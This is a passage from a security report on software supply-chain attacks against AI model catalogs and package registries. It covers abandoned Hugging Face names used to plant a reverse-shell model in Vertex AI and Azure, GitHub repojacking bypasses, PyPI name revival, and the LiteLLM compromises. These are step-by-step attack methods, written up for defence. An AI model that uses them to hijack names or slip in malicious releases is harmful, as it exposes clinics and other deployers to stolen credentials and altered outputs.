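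Suppose a provider adds DentalAI/toothfAIry to its catalog in January, DentalAI closes its account in March, and a clinic deploys the model in April. The clinic gets the January files if the provider copied them. If the provider listed only the name, the clinic gets whatever the name leads to in April, which could be an error, a redirect or files uploaded by a stranger who has registered DentalAI. Even if the provider tested the January files thoroughly, the clinic doesn't receive them in this case.

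Listing names lets the provider offer thousands of models without storing them, and customers get the developers' latest fixes at each new deployment. Microsoft's Hugging Face collection held over ten thousand models by May 2025 (Sambasivam, 2025, *Microsoft and Hugging Face expand collaboration to accelerate Open-Source AI Innovation*).

### Taking over a listed model

Saraf and Balassiano began with Vertex AI:

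1. They went through the Hugging Face models that Vertex AI offered and checked whether each owner's account still existed. Several owners had deleted their accounts, but Google still listed their models as deployable.

2. They registered one of the missing account names on Hugging Face and created a repository with the same name as the listed model.

3. They uploaded a model containing a reverse shell.

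4. Vertex AI deployed the model, and the researchers gained access to the endpoint's environment. They then removed the back door from the repository.

The researchers had access only to a dedicated container with limited scope in Google's cloud, and they don't report getting any further. An attacker with the same access could presumably still read what the customer sent to the model and change its answers, which would be serious for a clinic sending X-rays.

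The same steps worked on Azure AI Foundry. The researchers found several listed models without an owner, registered one of the names, and got a reverse shell when the model was deployed. This time they also obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, which they describe as an initial access point into the customer's environment. How much an attacker could do from there would depend on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint. Permission to read the company's stored files, for example, would be much more useful to an attacker than permission only to run a model.

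Hugging Face (2025) announced in May that the Azure collection would feature only models that had passed its security scans, stored their weights as safetensors and needed no remote code. Under those rules, the collection should not have included a model with a reverse shell. Saraf and Balassiano don't give the date of their Azure test, so it may have come before the announcement. Even if it came afterward, the rules describe the files a model has when Microsoft admits it. If the catalog then fetches the files by name, a new owner can replace the safetensors with something else.

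The third catalog belongs to Kaggle, Google's site for data science. Saraf and Balassiano found several reusable names among its thousands of Hugging Face models, but they don't report taking one over there. Some of these models may have been added automatically. Since May 2025, according to Hugging Face (2025), Kaggle has created a page for a public model when somebody runs a notebook that refers to it. (A notebook is a document that mixes code with its results.) The code still loads the model from the hub, so the page can remain after the owner has left.

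Saraf and Balassiano don't say how many orphaned models they found in any of the three catalogs, or which ones. They report "several" out of thousands, which suggests that a randomly chosen entry was very probably safe, but an attacker needs only one entry that customers still deploy.

### What the "verified" mark certified

Vertex AI put a green check mark next to models that Google had verified could be deployed on the platform, including ones whose owners were gone. Google's documentation also uses "verified" for deployment settings, such as the machine type, graphics card and serving software. Google had not checked the owner's identity or whether the account would keep the same owner, but a customer could easily read "verified" as a statement about the publisher or the safety of the files.

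Google Cloud says its support for a model doesn't guarantee that the model is free of vulnerabilities or malicious code. It automatically adds the latest popular models to the catalog and generates their settings, and it checks the repositories daily with Hugging Face's malware scanner. It currently blocks models flagged as unsafe in the scans. It marks suspicious models and those that might run remote code, but still lets customers deploy them.

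Hugging Face uses more reassuring wording for Azure, describing the weights in the catalog as "secure and verified". Its *Microsoft Azure documentation* bases that claim on four scanners, all of which examine files. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action. Even a perfect scan of the original toothfAIry could not detect what its next owner might upload.

Google also lets a company restrict its staff to models the company has vetted. This helps against lookalikes, but if the list identifies models by name, the approval also covers whatever a new owner uploads under an approved name.

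### What a daily scan catches

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalog every day for orphaned models and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This stops the researchers' version of the attack, because they started with accounts that were already missing.

Google hasn't explained exactly what the scan checks. If it only checks whether the owner's account exists, the results would be as follows:

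| What happens to the listed account | What the scan finds | Can customers deploy the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner deletes it and nobody takes the name | No account | No |
| A stranger registers the name before the next scan | An account | Yes, with the stranger's files |
| A stranger registered the name before Google began scanning | An account | Yes, with the stranger's files |
| A stranger registers the name after Google has blocked the model | An account again | Only if Google restores the mark |

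The second row is the most worrying. If an attacker takes twelve hours to register a released name, the daily scan has about an even chance of catching the missing account first. But an attacker could write a program that checks all the listed names every ten minutes and registers any that become free. The account would then be missing for at most ten of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the scan would catch it less than 1% of the time.

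The outcome in the last row depends on how Google treats a name that reappears on the hub. Restoring the mark automatically would be reasonable after a temporary fault, but it would also let an attacker revive a blocked entry by registering the abandoned account name.

The scan may also miss transferred models. If it tests whether a model loads instead of looking up its original owner, an orphaned name will pass because the hub redirects the request. Google also offers notebooks for deploying models that aren't in the catalog, and scanning the catalog can't protect people who use those.

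The malware scan might still catch a takeover that the search for orphans missed, although Hugging Face's scanners failed to flag the Qwen2 miners.

Google could close most of these gaps by pinning each model to the full commit hash of the version it tested, but somebody would then have to test every update to thousands of models.

### What the other companies did

Google's daily scan is the only change SecurityWeek described, and neither Microsoft nor Kaggle seems to have announced a fix for orphaned names. Hugging Face could protect every catalog by not letting anyone re-register the names of deleted accounts.

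Microsoft has since begun to store copies of Hugging Face models, which solves much of the problem. Sambasivam wrote in May 2025, over three months before the research came out, that Microsoft would host some Hugging Face weights so that customers could deploy them without connecting to the hub. But in January 2026, *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) described a new service, for models whose owners approve each user, that still downloaded the model at deployment using the customer's Hugging Face token. An attacker who took over such a model might therefore also have been able to steal the token.

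The newer system appeared in mid-2026. Hugging Face (2026) says Microsoft downloads the weights once, checks them against the model card and stores them in Azure. Microsoft also excludes or repairs models that would need to run a stranger's Python code. Deployments no longer contact the hub, so a later change of owner can't affect a model Microsoft has already copied. In July 2026 the collection contained thousands of models and was still in preview. Hugging Face presents the system as a convenience for large companies, not as a response to Saraf and Balassiano.

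However, if a stranger holds the name when Microsoft downloads the weights, Azure will store the stranger's version. Checking the weights against the model card doesn't help much, since the stranger also wrote the card. Microsoft also adds trending models every week, and the fake Privacy Filter repository reached the top of the trending list in less than a day. The screening would probably have rejected that repository because of its scripts, but doctored weights in a safetensors file would be much harder to detect.

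Google announced a different change in November 2025. Hugging Face's *Building for an Open Future* (2025) describes a planned gateway that will cache models on Google's network to make downloads faster. If the cache follows the latest version under each name, rather than keeping a tested copy, it will also deliver a new owner's files. Google Cloud also promised to scan and validate all Hugging Face models in Model Garden, but the announcement doesn't mention checking who owns the account.

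### A storage name that a stranger could claim

In June 2026, the same research group described a related flaw in how Vertex AI handled customers' own models. When a customer uploads a model, Google's Python library first puts the files in a bucket, a storage area in Google's cloud. No two buckets can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project ID and region (Hadad, 2026, *Pickle in the Middle*). Project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create a bucket with that name before the customer did.

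The library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, then uploaded the customer's model to the attacker's bucket. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it, which was enough time for a program but not for a person. In Hadad's test, the replacement was in place after 1.4 seconds. The replacement file was pickle-based, so its code ran when the customer deployed the model.

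The attack worked only if the customer used the default name and didn't already have that bucket in the region. It gave more access than the earlier attack on Vertex AI. Hadad obtained a credential that could read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. The credential could also list the names of the customer's datasets and tables, though Hadad doesn't report reading the data in them.

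The customer in this case had never owned the name, so the attack is closer to what Checkmarx found about folder names such as `checkpoints` than to the reuse of an abandoned account. But as in the catalogs, the software used whatever it found under the expected name without checking that it belonged to the right person.

Google had already fixed this mistake in Vertex AI Experiments, another part of the platform. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, version 1.133.0 corrected a flaw with predictable bucket names there. Hadad found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, with the help of a language model that searched the code for such patterns.

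Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. On 31 March, Google added a random string to the bucket's name, and on 15 April it added a check that the bucket belongs to the customer. Customers need version 1.148.0 or later of the library to get both fixes. A random string wouldn't suit model names, which people have to recognize and share. A model catalog could more easily adopt the ownership check by recording which account held a name when it listed the model and refusing to deploy the model if a different account holds the name later.

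## Did code registries face the same takeovers, and did their fixes hold?

GitHub had the redirect problem ten years before Legit Security described it on Hugging Face. According to GitHub's *Repository redirects are here!*, the site began forwarding requests in May 2013 whenever an owner renamed a repository or account, or transferred a repository to someone else. The announcement told users they didn't have to do anything and didn't mention that a stranger might register the old name.

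Five years later, GitHub's *New tools for open source maintainers* (2018) introduced a rule to protect against takeovers. GitHub retired the name of an open-source project if people had cloned it (downloaded it with its history) more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. Anyone could still register the old username, but they couldn't create a repository under it with a retired name.

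The current rule, in GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, covers more cases. When an owner renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the old owner/repository combination if the repository is public and meets any of these conditions:

- It had more than 100 clones in the week before the rename.
- It had more than 100 uses in GitHub Actions that week. Actions is GitHub's service for automated jobs such as testing, and a job can borrow ready-made steps from other people's repositories.
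- It contains a step listed on GitHub's marketplace.

GitHub also hosts container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. It retires the name of a public image with more than 5,000 downloads.

Retiring a repository name can also lock out its rightful owner. Forum user XuHandsome, in *After the acount username changed, The repository [name] has been retired*, described renaming one account and giving its old username to a second account. GitHub then refused to let the second account create a repository called kxs because the first had owned one, even though both accounts belonged to the same person.

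### Four ways around GitHub's rule

GitHub's check was meant to stop people from creating a repository under a retired name. But the name has two halves, and researchers kept finding ways to bring the halves together without triggering the check:

| Method | Reported to GitHub | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create the repository in another account, then rename that account | 8 November 2021 | Late May 2022, after a failed fix in March |
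| Start a transfer of the repository, rename the receiving account, then accept the transfer | 13 June 2022 | 19 September 2022 |
| A method found by Joren Vrancken | 2022 | Date not given |
| Create the repository and rename the account at almost the same moment | 1 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 |

Checkmarx found the other three. Its dates imply that at least one method worked for about 16 of the 22 months between the first report and the last fix.

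Checkmarx's *GitHub RepoJacking Weakness Exploited in the Wild by Attackers* reports that GitHub announced a fix for the first method in March 2022, but Checkmarx discovered on 11 May that the method still worked. Within two weeks, an attacker had used it to take over hautelook/phpass, a PHP package for handling passwords. Packagist, the PHP registry, copied new releases from GitHub automatically, so it distributed the attacker's version as well. Packagist has since closed that route.

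Checkmarx's *Attacking the Software Supply Chain with a Simple Rename* (October 2022) counted more than 10,000 Go, Swift and PHP packages whose owners had changed their usernames. Tools for these languages often fetch code through GitHub names. A year later, Checkmarx's *Persistent Threat* put the number at over 4,000, without explaining the difference. These packages would be at risk if somebody found another bypass.

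Owners can't easily find out whether GitHub has protected an old name, because the error message described in GitHub's *Username reference* appears only when somebody tries to create the repository.

### How many old names could a stranger claim?

The largest count comes from Aqua Security's 2023 *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking*. Researchers tested a random 1% of 125 million repository names drawn from June 2019 data in a public archive of GitHub activity. They counted a name as vulnerable if it redirected and its old owner's account no longer existed. Of the 1.25 million names tested, 36,983 were vulnerable, or just under 3%.

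Aqua Security extrapolated this rate to all of GitHub, which had more than 300 million repositories. That extrapolation is doubtful because the names in the sample had had four years to go out of use. Even within the archive alone, though, 3% of 125 million names is about 3.7 million.

The count includes names that GitHub had retired, which Aqua Security left in because researchers had bypassed the protection so often. It also includes names that nobody uses any more, which are worthless to an attacker.

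Some of the names were in use, though. An installation script published by the ride-hailing company Lyft downloaded and ran files from YesGraph/Dominus, and anyone could have registered the name YesGraph. Google instructed people to clone a mathematics program from socraticorg, the old account of a company it had bought. Both companies fixed the problem. When the researchers took over several old names as a test, their code ran on machines connected to some large companies.

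### Would GitHub's rule protect models?

In GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), Kevin Backhouse defends the popularity threshold for retiring names. He argues that retiring a name can inconvenience its owner and that an attack on a repository below the threshold is unlikely to do much damage. He adds that most developers get their software from registries such as npm and PyPI, where a hijacker would also need the maintainer's login.

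That is a reasonable argument for GitHub, but model hubs have no such registry in between, so whoever holds the name supplies the files.

The threshold would also leave out most models on Hugging Face. Most have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so very few of those could have had more than 100 in the week that matters. A dental model used by thirty clinics might never qualify, although a cavity it missed would be just as bad for the patient as one missed by a famous model.

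Aqua Security points out another problem: a project may have few users when it changes hands and become popular only afterwards. If Dentalligence bought toothfAIry early and then promoted it, thousands of people might follow old tutorials to DentalAI/toothfAIry, but the hub would have judged the old name by its traffic before the sale.

GitHub's rule retires the combination of owner and repository name but leaves the username available. If a model hub used the same rule, a stranger could register DentalAI even after DentalAI/toothfAIry was retired, and publish toothfAIry-2 there. Programs that still use the old name would be safe, but people browsing the hub could easily mistake the stranger's model for the next version.

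Backhouse also suggests a check that doesn't depend on popularity. GitHub gives each repository a number that never changes, even after a rename. If a stranger creates a new repository under the old name, it gets a different number, so a program that recorded the original can detect the swap and stop. If the hub supplied such a number, a model catalog could use it in its own ownership check.

### How a lapsed web address gave away a Python package

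Retiring names does nothing when a stranger gets into the original owner's account. In May 2022, somebody did this to ctx, a small Python package that had not changed since 2014. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* gives the times, in UTC:

1. The maintainer's PyPI account used an email address at a private domain, and the registration of that domain expired.

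2. On 14 May at 18:40, the attacker registered the domain. Yunus Aydın, a security researcher in Istanbul who claimed responsibility for the attacks on both ctx and phpass, said it cost him $5, according to The Hacker News (2022).

3. Whoever controls a domain decides where its mail goes. The attacker could therefore re-create the maintainer's mailbox and receive messages from PyPI.

4. At 18:52, the attacker reset the account's password. The maintainer had not turned on two-factor authentication, which would have required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

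5. At 19:18, the first malicious release appeared on PyPI. It collected the user's environment variables and sent them to an outside server.

The takeover took 38 minutes. The malicious releases stayed online for nearly ten days, until several people reported them. PyPI's administrators then removed the project, froze the account and blocked the name.

On 21 May, the original files disappeared from PyPI, and minutes later the attacker uploaded new ones, including a malicious file that reused the old version number, 0.1.2. A programmer who had asked for exactly version 0.1.2 could have received the malicious file. If the programmer had also recorded the original file's hash, the installation would have failed.

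Python Security estimates that PyPI delivered about 27,000 malicious copies of ctx. The package normally had around 1,600 downloads a day, and most of the increase came from mirrors fetching the new releases. Only one other project on PyPI declared ctx as a dependency, so the number of victims was probably far below 27,000.

### Expired domains on npm and PyPI

Many other maintainers had let their domains lapse. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined the public records of 1.63 million JavaScript packages in June 2021. Their maintainers' email addresses used about 93,000 domains.

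The researchers first ran a bulk search at the domain seller GoDaddy, which listed 5,346 of the domains as available. When they checked 50 of these individually, 33 were not for sale, so they checked all 5,346 by hand and confirmed that 2,818 were available. The affected maintainers owned 8,494 packages, which averaged 53,000 downloads over the previous year. At Aydın's price, all 2,818 domains would have cost about $14,000.

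Zahan and colleagues didn't try to take over any accounts. Some maintainers may have used two-factor authentication or a different email address for their npm account, so an attacker probably couldn't have hijacked all 8,494 packages. But the bulk search may have missed domains that were for sale.

Some of these packages are also far more popular than the average. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at the company Illustria found one in 2023 that had roughly 4 million installations a week and was open to a similar takeover. The researchers warned its maintainer in time.

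PyPI now checks whether the domains in its users' email addresses have expired, according to its *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). It ran a bulk check in April 2025 and began regular checks that June. An expired domain usually goes through a grace period of up to 45 days, a 30-day redemption period in which the owner can still buy it back, and five days pending deletion before a stranger can register it. PyPI checks every 30 days, so it will probably notice before the domain changes hands. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating its email addresses as verified and won't send password resets to them.

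By mid-August 2025, PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 email addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first batch. We don't know how many of the accounts that used them an attacker would have tried to take over. PyPI also requires two-factor authentication for any account active since the start of 2024, so the domain check matters most for accounts that have been dormant since before then.

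This check would have stopped the ctx attack at the password reset, provided the domain had expired in the usual way. It doesn't detect domains sold before they expire. An attacker might also persuade PyPI's staff to restore access by presenting other accounts as proof of identity, if those accounts used the same lapsed address. The check also can't help if someone steals a maintainer's current password.

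Model hubs could adopt this fix almost unchanged. It protects an account with one obscure model as well as it protects a famous one, with little inconvenience to honest users. It would also make keeping an unused account, as Runway did, safer for a departing developer. If the developer's email domain later lapsed, a stranger who got into the account would have its real name, history and followers, which would be more useful to an attacker than registering the name from scratch.

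### What happens when a Python project's owner deletes it

PyPI has done less about names that owners give up deliberately. When an owner deletes a project, anyone can immediately register its name. JFrog called the resulting attack *Revival Hijack* in 2024.

JFrog's researchers tested this kind of takeover with a harmless package. They published version 1.0.0 from one account, deleted the project, and uploaded version 4.0.0 under the same name from a different account. Python's standard installer, pip, showed the new package as an ordinary update and installed it without warning that the owner had changed.

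They counted 120,000 deleted names. About 22,000 remained after they excluded malware and spam and kept only projects that had more than 100,000 downloads or had been active for over six months. Owners and administrators removed an average of 309 more projects each month.

To keep attackers away from the most downloaded names, JFrog registered them itself and uploaded empty packages. Three months later, these had almost 200,000 downloads:

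| Project | Downloads before deletion | Downloads of the empty package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| jaydebeapi3 | 621,968 | 178,359 |
| discord-components | 7,248,408 | 7,748 |
| gingerit | 363,463 | 5,664 |
| fluidasserts | 10,555,786 | Not in the top ten, so no more than 395 |

One name, jaydebeapi3, accounted for about 89% of the total. The Python plugin for IntelliJ, a popular programming tool, still recommended the package five years after its owner deleted it. The most popular project on JFrog's list, fluidasserts, attracted almost nobody.

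JFrog argues that a malicious package would have run in the vast majority of these downloads. That estimate seems too high, since mirrors caused much of the extra traffic to ctx. But the figures still count against any rule based on past popularity. A deleted name is dangerous if something still refers to it, and old download counts don't show whether anything does. For models, a forgotten catalog entry could have the same effect as the IntelliJ plugin.

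An attacker had already used the technique by then. On 30 March 2024, the owner of pingdomv3, a package for working with a website-monitoring service, deleted it after warning that it was no longer supported. An account called Jinnis took the name almost immediately and uploaded the same code under a higher version number. On 12 April, Jinnis added code that would download and run further instructions, but only on machines that build software automatically. JFrog received an empty response from the attacker's server and never learned what those instructions were. PyPI removed the package and blocked the name.

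### Why PyPI still releases deleted names

PyPI could prevent these takeovers by adding every deleted name to the list it already uses to block the names of malicious packages. At 309 names a month, the list would grow by fewer than 4,000 a year. PyPI's security team told JFrog that the Python community had been discussing a change to the deletion policy since July 2022 without reaching a conclusion. The team also pointed out that PyPI warns owners before they delete a project.

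Another approach is to stop owners from deleting established projects. Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, proposed letting owners delete a normal release only within 72 hours of uploading it. Nine of the 13 registries they compared already restricted deletion. The rule was mainly meant to keep deletions from breaking other people's programs, but it would also have kept most names from becoming available for reuse. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion made it clear that PyPI's policies should not be set through Python's formal proposal process.

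Woodruff and Challande had also rejected a rule based on downloads, partly because some niche projects are critical despite having few users. The same objection applies to GitHub's threshold.

Owners can now keep a project's name by archiving the project instead of deleting it, but this protects only the names of owners who choose to do so. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency team CERT.at, confirms that in March 2026 strangers could still register names that their owners had deleted.

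Its example is umap, whose new owner reused the last version number. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a file that already existed, but a Python release can contain several kinds of file. The original author had uploaded only the source code, so the new owner was able to add an empty ready-to-install package as version 0.1.1. Version 0.1.2 then sent basic details of the user's machine to an outside server, and OSV's *MAL-2025-192992* (2025) classifies it as a probable security test.

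Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). This stops someone with a stolen account from adding a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI knew of no case of this, although the ctx attacker came close by reusing version 0.1.2 after the original files were gone. The rule may not stop a new owner like umap's, because a release under a re-created project could count as new.

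A model pinned to a full commit hash already has stronger protection than this.

Model hubs can learn more from PyPI about the risk of deleted accounts than about how to fix it. A hub would have to retire the names itself, and JFrog's figures suggest that it should retire more than just the popular ones.

### One name in two indexes

PyTorch's developers lost control of a package name without giving it up or losing an account. In December 2022, they offered nightly test builds of PyTorch from their own package index. These builds needed another package, torchtriton, which the developers published only on that index. Nobody had registered torchtriton on PyPI.

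Somebody did so that month. Pip normally searched both indexes when people installed the nightly version, and from 25 to 30 December Linux users who installed it that way got the stranger's torchtriton.

PyTorch (2022) attributes this to PyPI taking precedence. Stufft (2023) instead says in *PEP 708* that pip puts the files from all its indexes into one list and chooses the best match, wherever it comes from. In that case, an attacker can get their package chosen by giving it a higher version number.

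The false package contained a program that read environment variables, keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It ran only if the user's code loaded the triton component, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The uploader later denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022), but users had no way to check that it was deleted.

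PyTorch's developers renamed the package to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. This fixed PyTorch's problem, but every other project with a private index still had to protect its own names.

As a general fix, Stufft proposed that pip stop with an error if it found the same name in two indexes, unless the indexes declared that both copies belonged to the same project. The Python community provisionally accepted the idea in 2023, on condition that PyPI, a second index and pip all implemented it. Only PyPI seems to have done so, and the proposal was formally rejected in 2026. In the forum thread *Proposal*, the reviewer who had set the conditions complained that it had mainly held up other work on the problem.

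Checkmarx found a simpler version of this confusion in model loading when the `checkpoints` folder was missing. Otherwise, the Hugging Face library sends requests to one hub address at a time, so it doesn't combine two hubs the way pip combines indexes. A company's internal server might combine two sources if it holds private models and fetches any missing ones from the public hub.

Suppose a clinic keeps a private model called clinic-ai/xray on such a server, and somebody deletes the model by accident. The server might then look for clinic-ai/xray on Hugging Face, where a stranger could own the name clinic-ai. Stufft's error wouldn't appear, because only one copy would be left. The clinic could prevent this by registering clinic-ai on Hugging Face, or by configuring its server never to look there for names that begin with clinic-ai.

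## How do attackers take over the genuine publisher?

A clinic that gets every name right can still load an attacker's files if the attacker can upload as DentalAI. This is the hardest failure for a user to see because the publisher's account is genuine. The repository is at its usual address, the account is years old, and the downloads and likes come from people who used the real model. The only change is a new commit on `main`, just as there would be if DentalAI had fixed a bug.

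Attackers usually get in by one of these routes:

- They find an access token that somebody left in public code. It works until the owner revokes it.
- They phish a maintainer, typically with an email that leads to a copy of the login page.
- They tamper with the build system, the service that turns source code into a finished release, so that the project's own machinery publishes the malware.
- They compromise a tool that the build system runs, and the tool steals the credentials stored there.

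An expired email domain can also give away an account, as happened with ctx.

The best-documented cases involve Python libraries for AI rather than models. They still matter to people who only want a model, because the library runs on the same machine. For example, pinning toothfAIry to a commit hash does not protect a clinic if the software that loads the model is malicious.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

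Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for detecting objects in images. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious releases of the library that installed a cryptocurrency miner. They were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) shows that the releases came in two waves, by different routes.

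The first wave came from the project's own build system on GitHub Actions. Builds often keep downloaded components in a cache so that the next build runs faster. The attacker got altered files into the cache, and the official release job packed them into the library. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the changes.

One user reported that version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub, and another that the processor was running at 100% (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). A cryptocurrency miner is easy to notice because it uses so much computing power. A program that copied the user's passwords and then stopped might have gone unnoticed for longer.

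In the second wave, the attacker used an old PyPI token to upload more malicious releases directly, without going through the build system. Ultralytics had already moved to trusted publishing, in which the build system proves its identity for each upload instead of using a stored token. But the old token, perhaps left over from before the change, was still valid, and the build could still access it.

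Investigators could tell the waves apart because PyPI keeps attestations, which are signed records of the build that produced a file. The first malicious releases had genuine attestations because the official workflow had built them. The later ones had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once installation tools check attestations. That would help against a stolen token, but not against a poisoned build, because its files would have genuine attestations.

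### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that holds the API keys for all the AI services they pay for, which makes it a good place to steal credentials.

The March attack began with a different piece of software:

1. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security problems.

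2. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning its version, and the attackers obtained LiteLLM's PyPI token, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

3. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

4. The new versions searched each machine for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

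Attackers can use credentials stolen from one project to compromise the next. Datadog Security Labs traced the same campaign through Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. Aqua Security and Checkmarx had both studied reusable names on GitHub, so knowing about these attacks doesn't guarantee avoiding them. Three days after compromising LiteLLM, the attackers used the same method on telnyx, a package for telephone services.

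The reports differ on how long the malicious versions were online. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes and Snyk about three hours, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and can break the time down into 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and about as long again before PyPI acted.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that period. The number of victims is much less certain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and its pipeline count is more than three times the number of downloads. One download can serve several pipelines, but the count more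 likely includes pipelines that could have received the malware, whether or not they did. It is unclear how many of the organizations lost credentials.

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week and hired outside investigators. It also adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

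Seven months later, attackers published another malicious LiteLLM release, this time through the rebuilt system. LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers explain how in unusual detail (Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*):

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked this one.

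2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave the owner's full access to every repository.

3. The attacker used the token to run jobs in internal repositories that collected the secrets stored there, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.

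4. The attacker tried to point the release system at a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved. The attacker then switched off the restrictions with the owner's token and made the change anyway.

5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve a release. That same week, it had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes faster, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang point out that an organization owner could have removed the rule, so keeping it might not have stopped the attackers.

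LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker did not need to steal the signing key, because the pipeline signed the malware like any other release.

The copy on PyPI was frozen 1 hour and 43 minutes after publication. The container images stayed up for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to them. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

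Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the accounts could run. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

LiteLLM's changes after March focused on its release system. The weak point in October was an experimental tool outside that system, with a token powerful enough to rewrite the system's rules. Agents that only propose code changes don't need an owner's token, but other companies have presumably given their agents one too.

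### Leaked tokens for real Hugging Face accounts

The best evidence for models comes from November 2023, when the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens that people had left in public code. The researchers then checked with Hugging Face whether each token was still valid, who owned it and what it could be used to do.

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports 1,681 valid Hugging Face API tokens, which gave some access to 723 organizations' accounts. Of these, 655 had write as well as read access, and 77 could write to an organization's repositories. Those 77 were the most dangerous. They gave control over the accounts of Meta's Llama models, BigScience Workshop (the publisher of Bloom), and EleutherAI (the publisher of Pythia).

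To prove that the tokens gave them write access, the researchers created a repository called "test" in the meta-llama organization. An attacker could have changed an existing model instead. In the same year, other researchers had to drop a letter from EleutherAI's name to publish their altered model. With one of these tokens, they could have published it from EleutherAI's real account.

One employee's carelessness can expose a company's models. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, an ordinary write token covers every repository its holder may write to, including those of organizations. An engineer might create a token to upload a hobby project and leave it in the published code, where anyone who finds it could use it to change the employer's models.

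Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face had already retired an older kind of token that belonged to organizations, but Lasso found that these tokens could still download private models, including one of Microsoft's. Hugging Face then blocked those downloads.

Lasso also recommended that Hugging Face look for exposed tokens and revoke them, as GitHub does with its own. Hugging Face now lets anyone who finds a leaked token revoke it by sending it to the hub, and the owner gets an email. The hub gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use the service to test stolen tokens.

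Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count. The hub has grown several times over since then, but better token types have become available, so the number could have risen or fallen.

### Has anyone hijacked a major developer's official models?

There seems to be no documented case of attackers taking over a well-known lab's model repository and using it to do harm. The closest example on a model hub is Lasso's empty test repository, which did no harm. Attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's official Python package in May 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, but that package is software for calling Mistral's models, not a model repository. In July 2026 somebody broke into Hugging Face itself, rather than a publisher's account. Some of the older accounts that spread fake game cheats on the hub appear to have been hijacked, but they didn't belong to well-known labs.

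Attackers may get more from libraries than from models. A Python package can run code on every machine that installs it, and LiteLLM is installed many times a minute. A major developer's model usually comes as a safetensors file, which doesn't run code, so an attacker who wanted to steal passwords would have to add a pickle file or a script to a page that many people watch.

Someone who wanted to alter the model's answers would have a better reason to target the official repository, and that attack would also be harder to discover because altered weights don't slow down the computer or contact a strange server. So the lack of known cases is decent evidence that nobody has used a major lab's repository to spread ordinary malware on a large scale, but weak evidence that nobody has quietly changed a model.

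### What would have stopped each attack?

Developers have three main defences: trusted publishing, tokens with narrow permissions and two-factor login.

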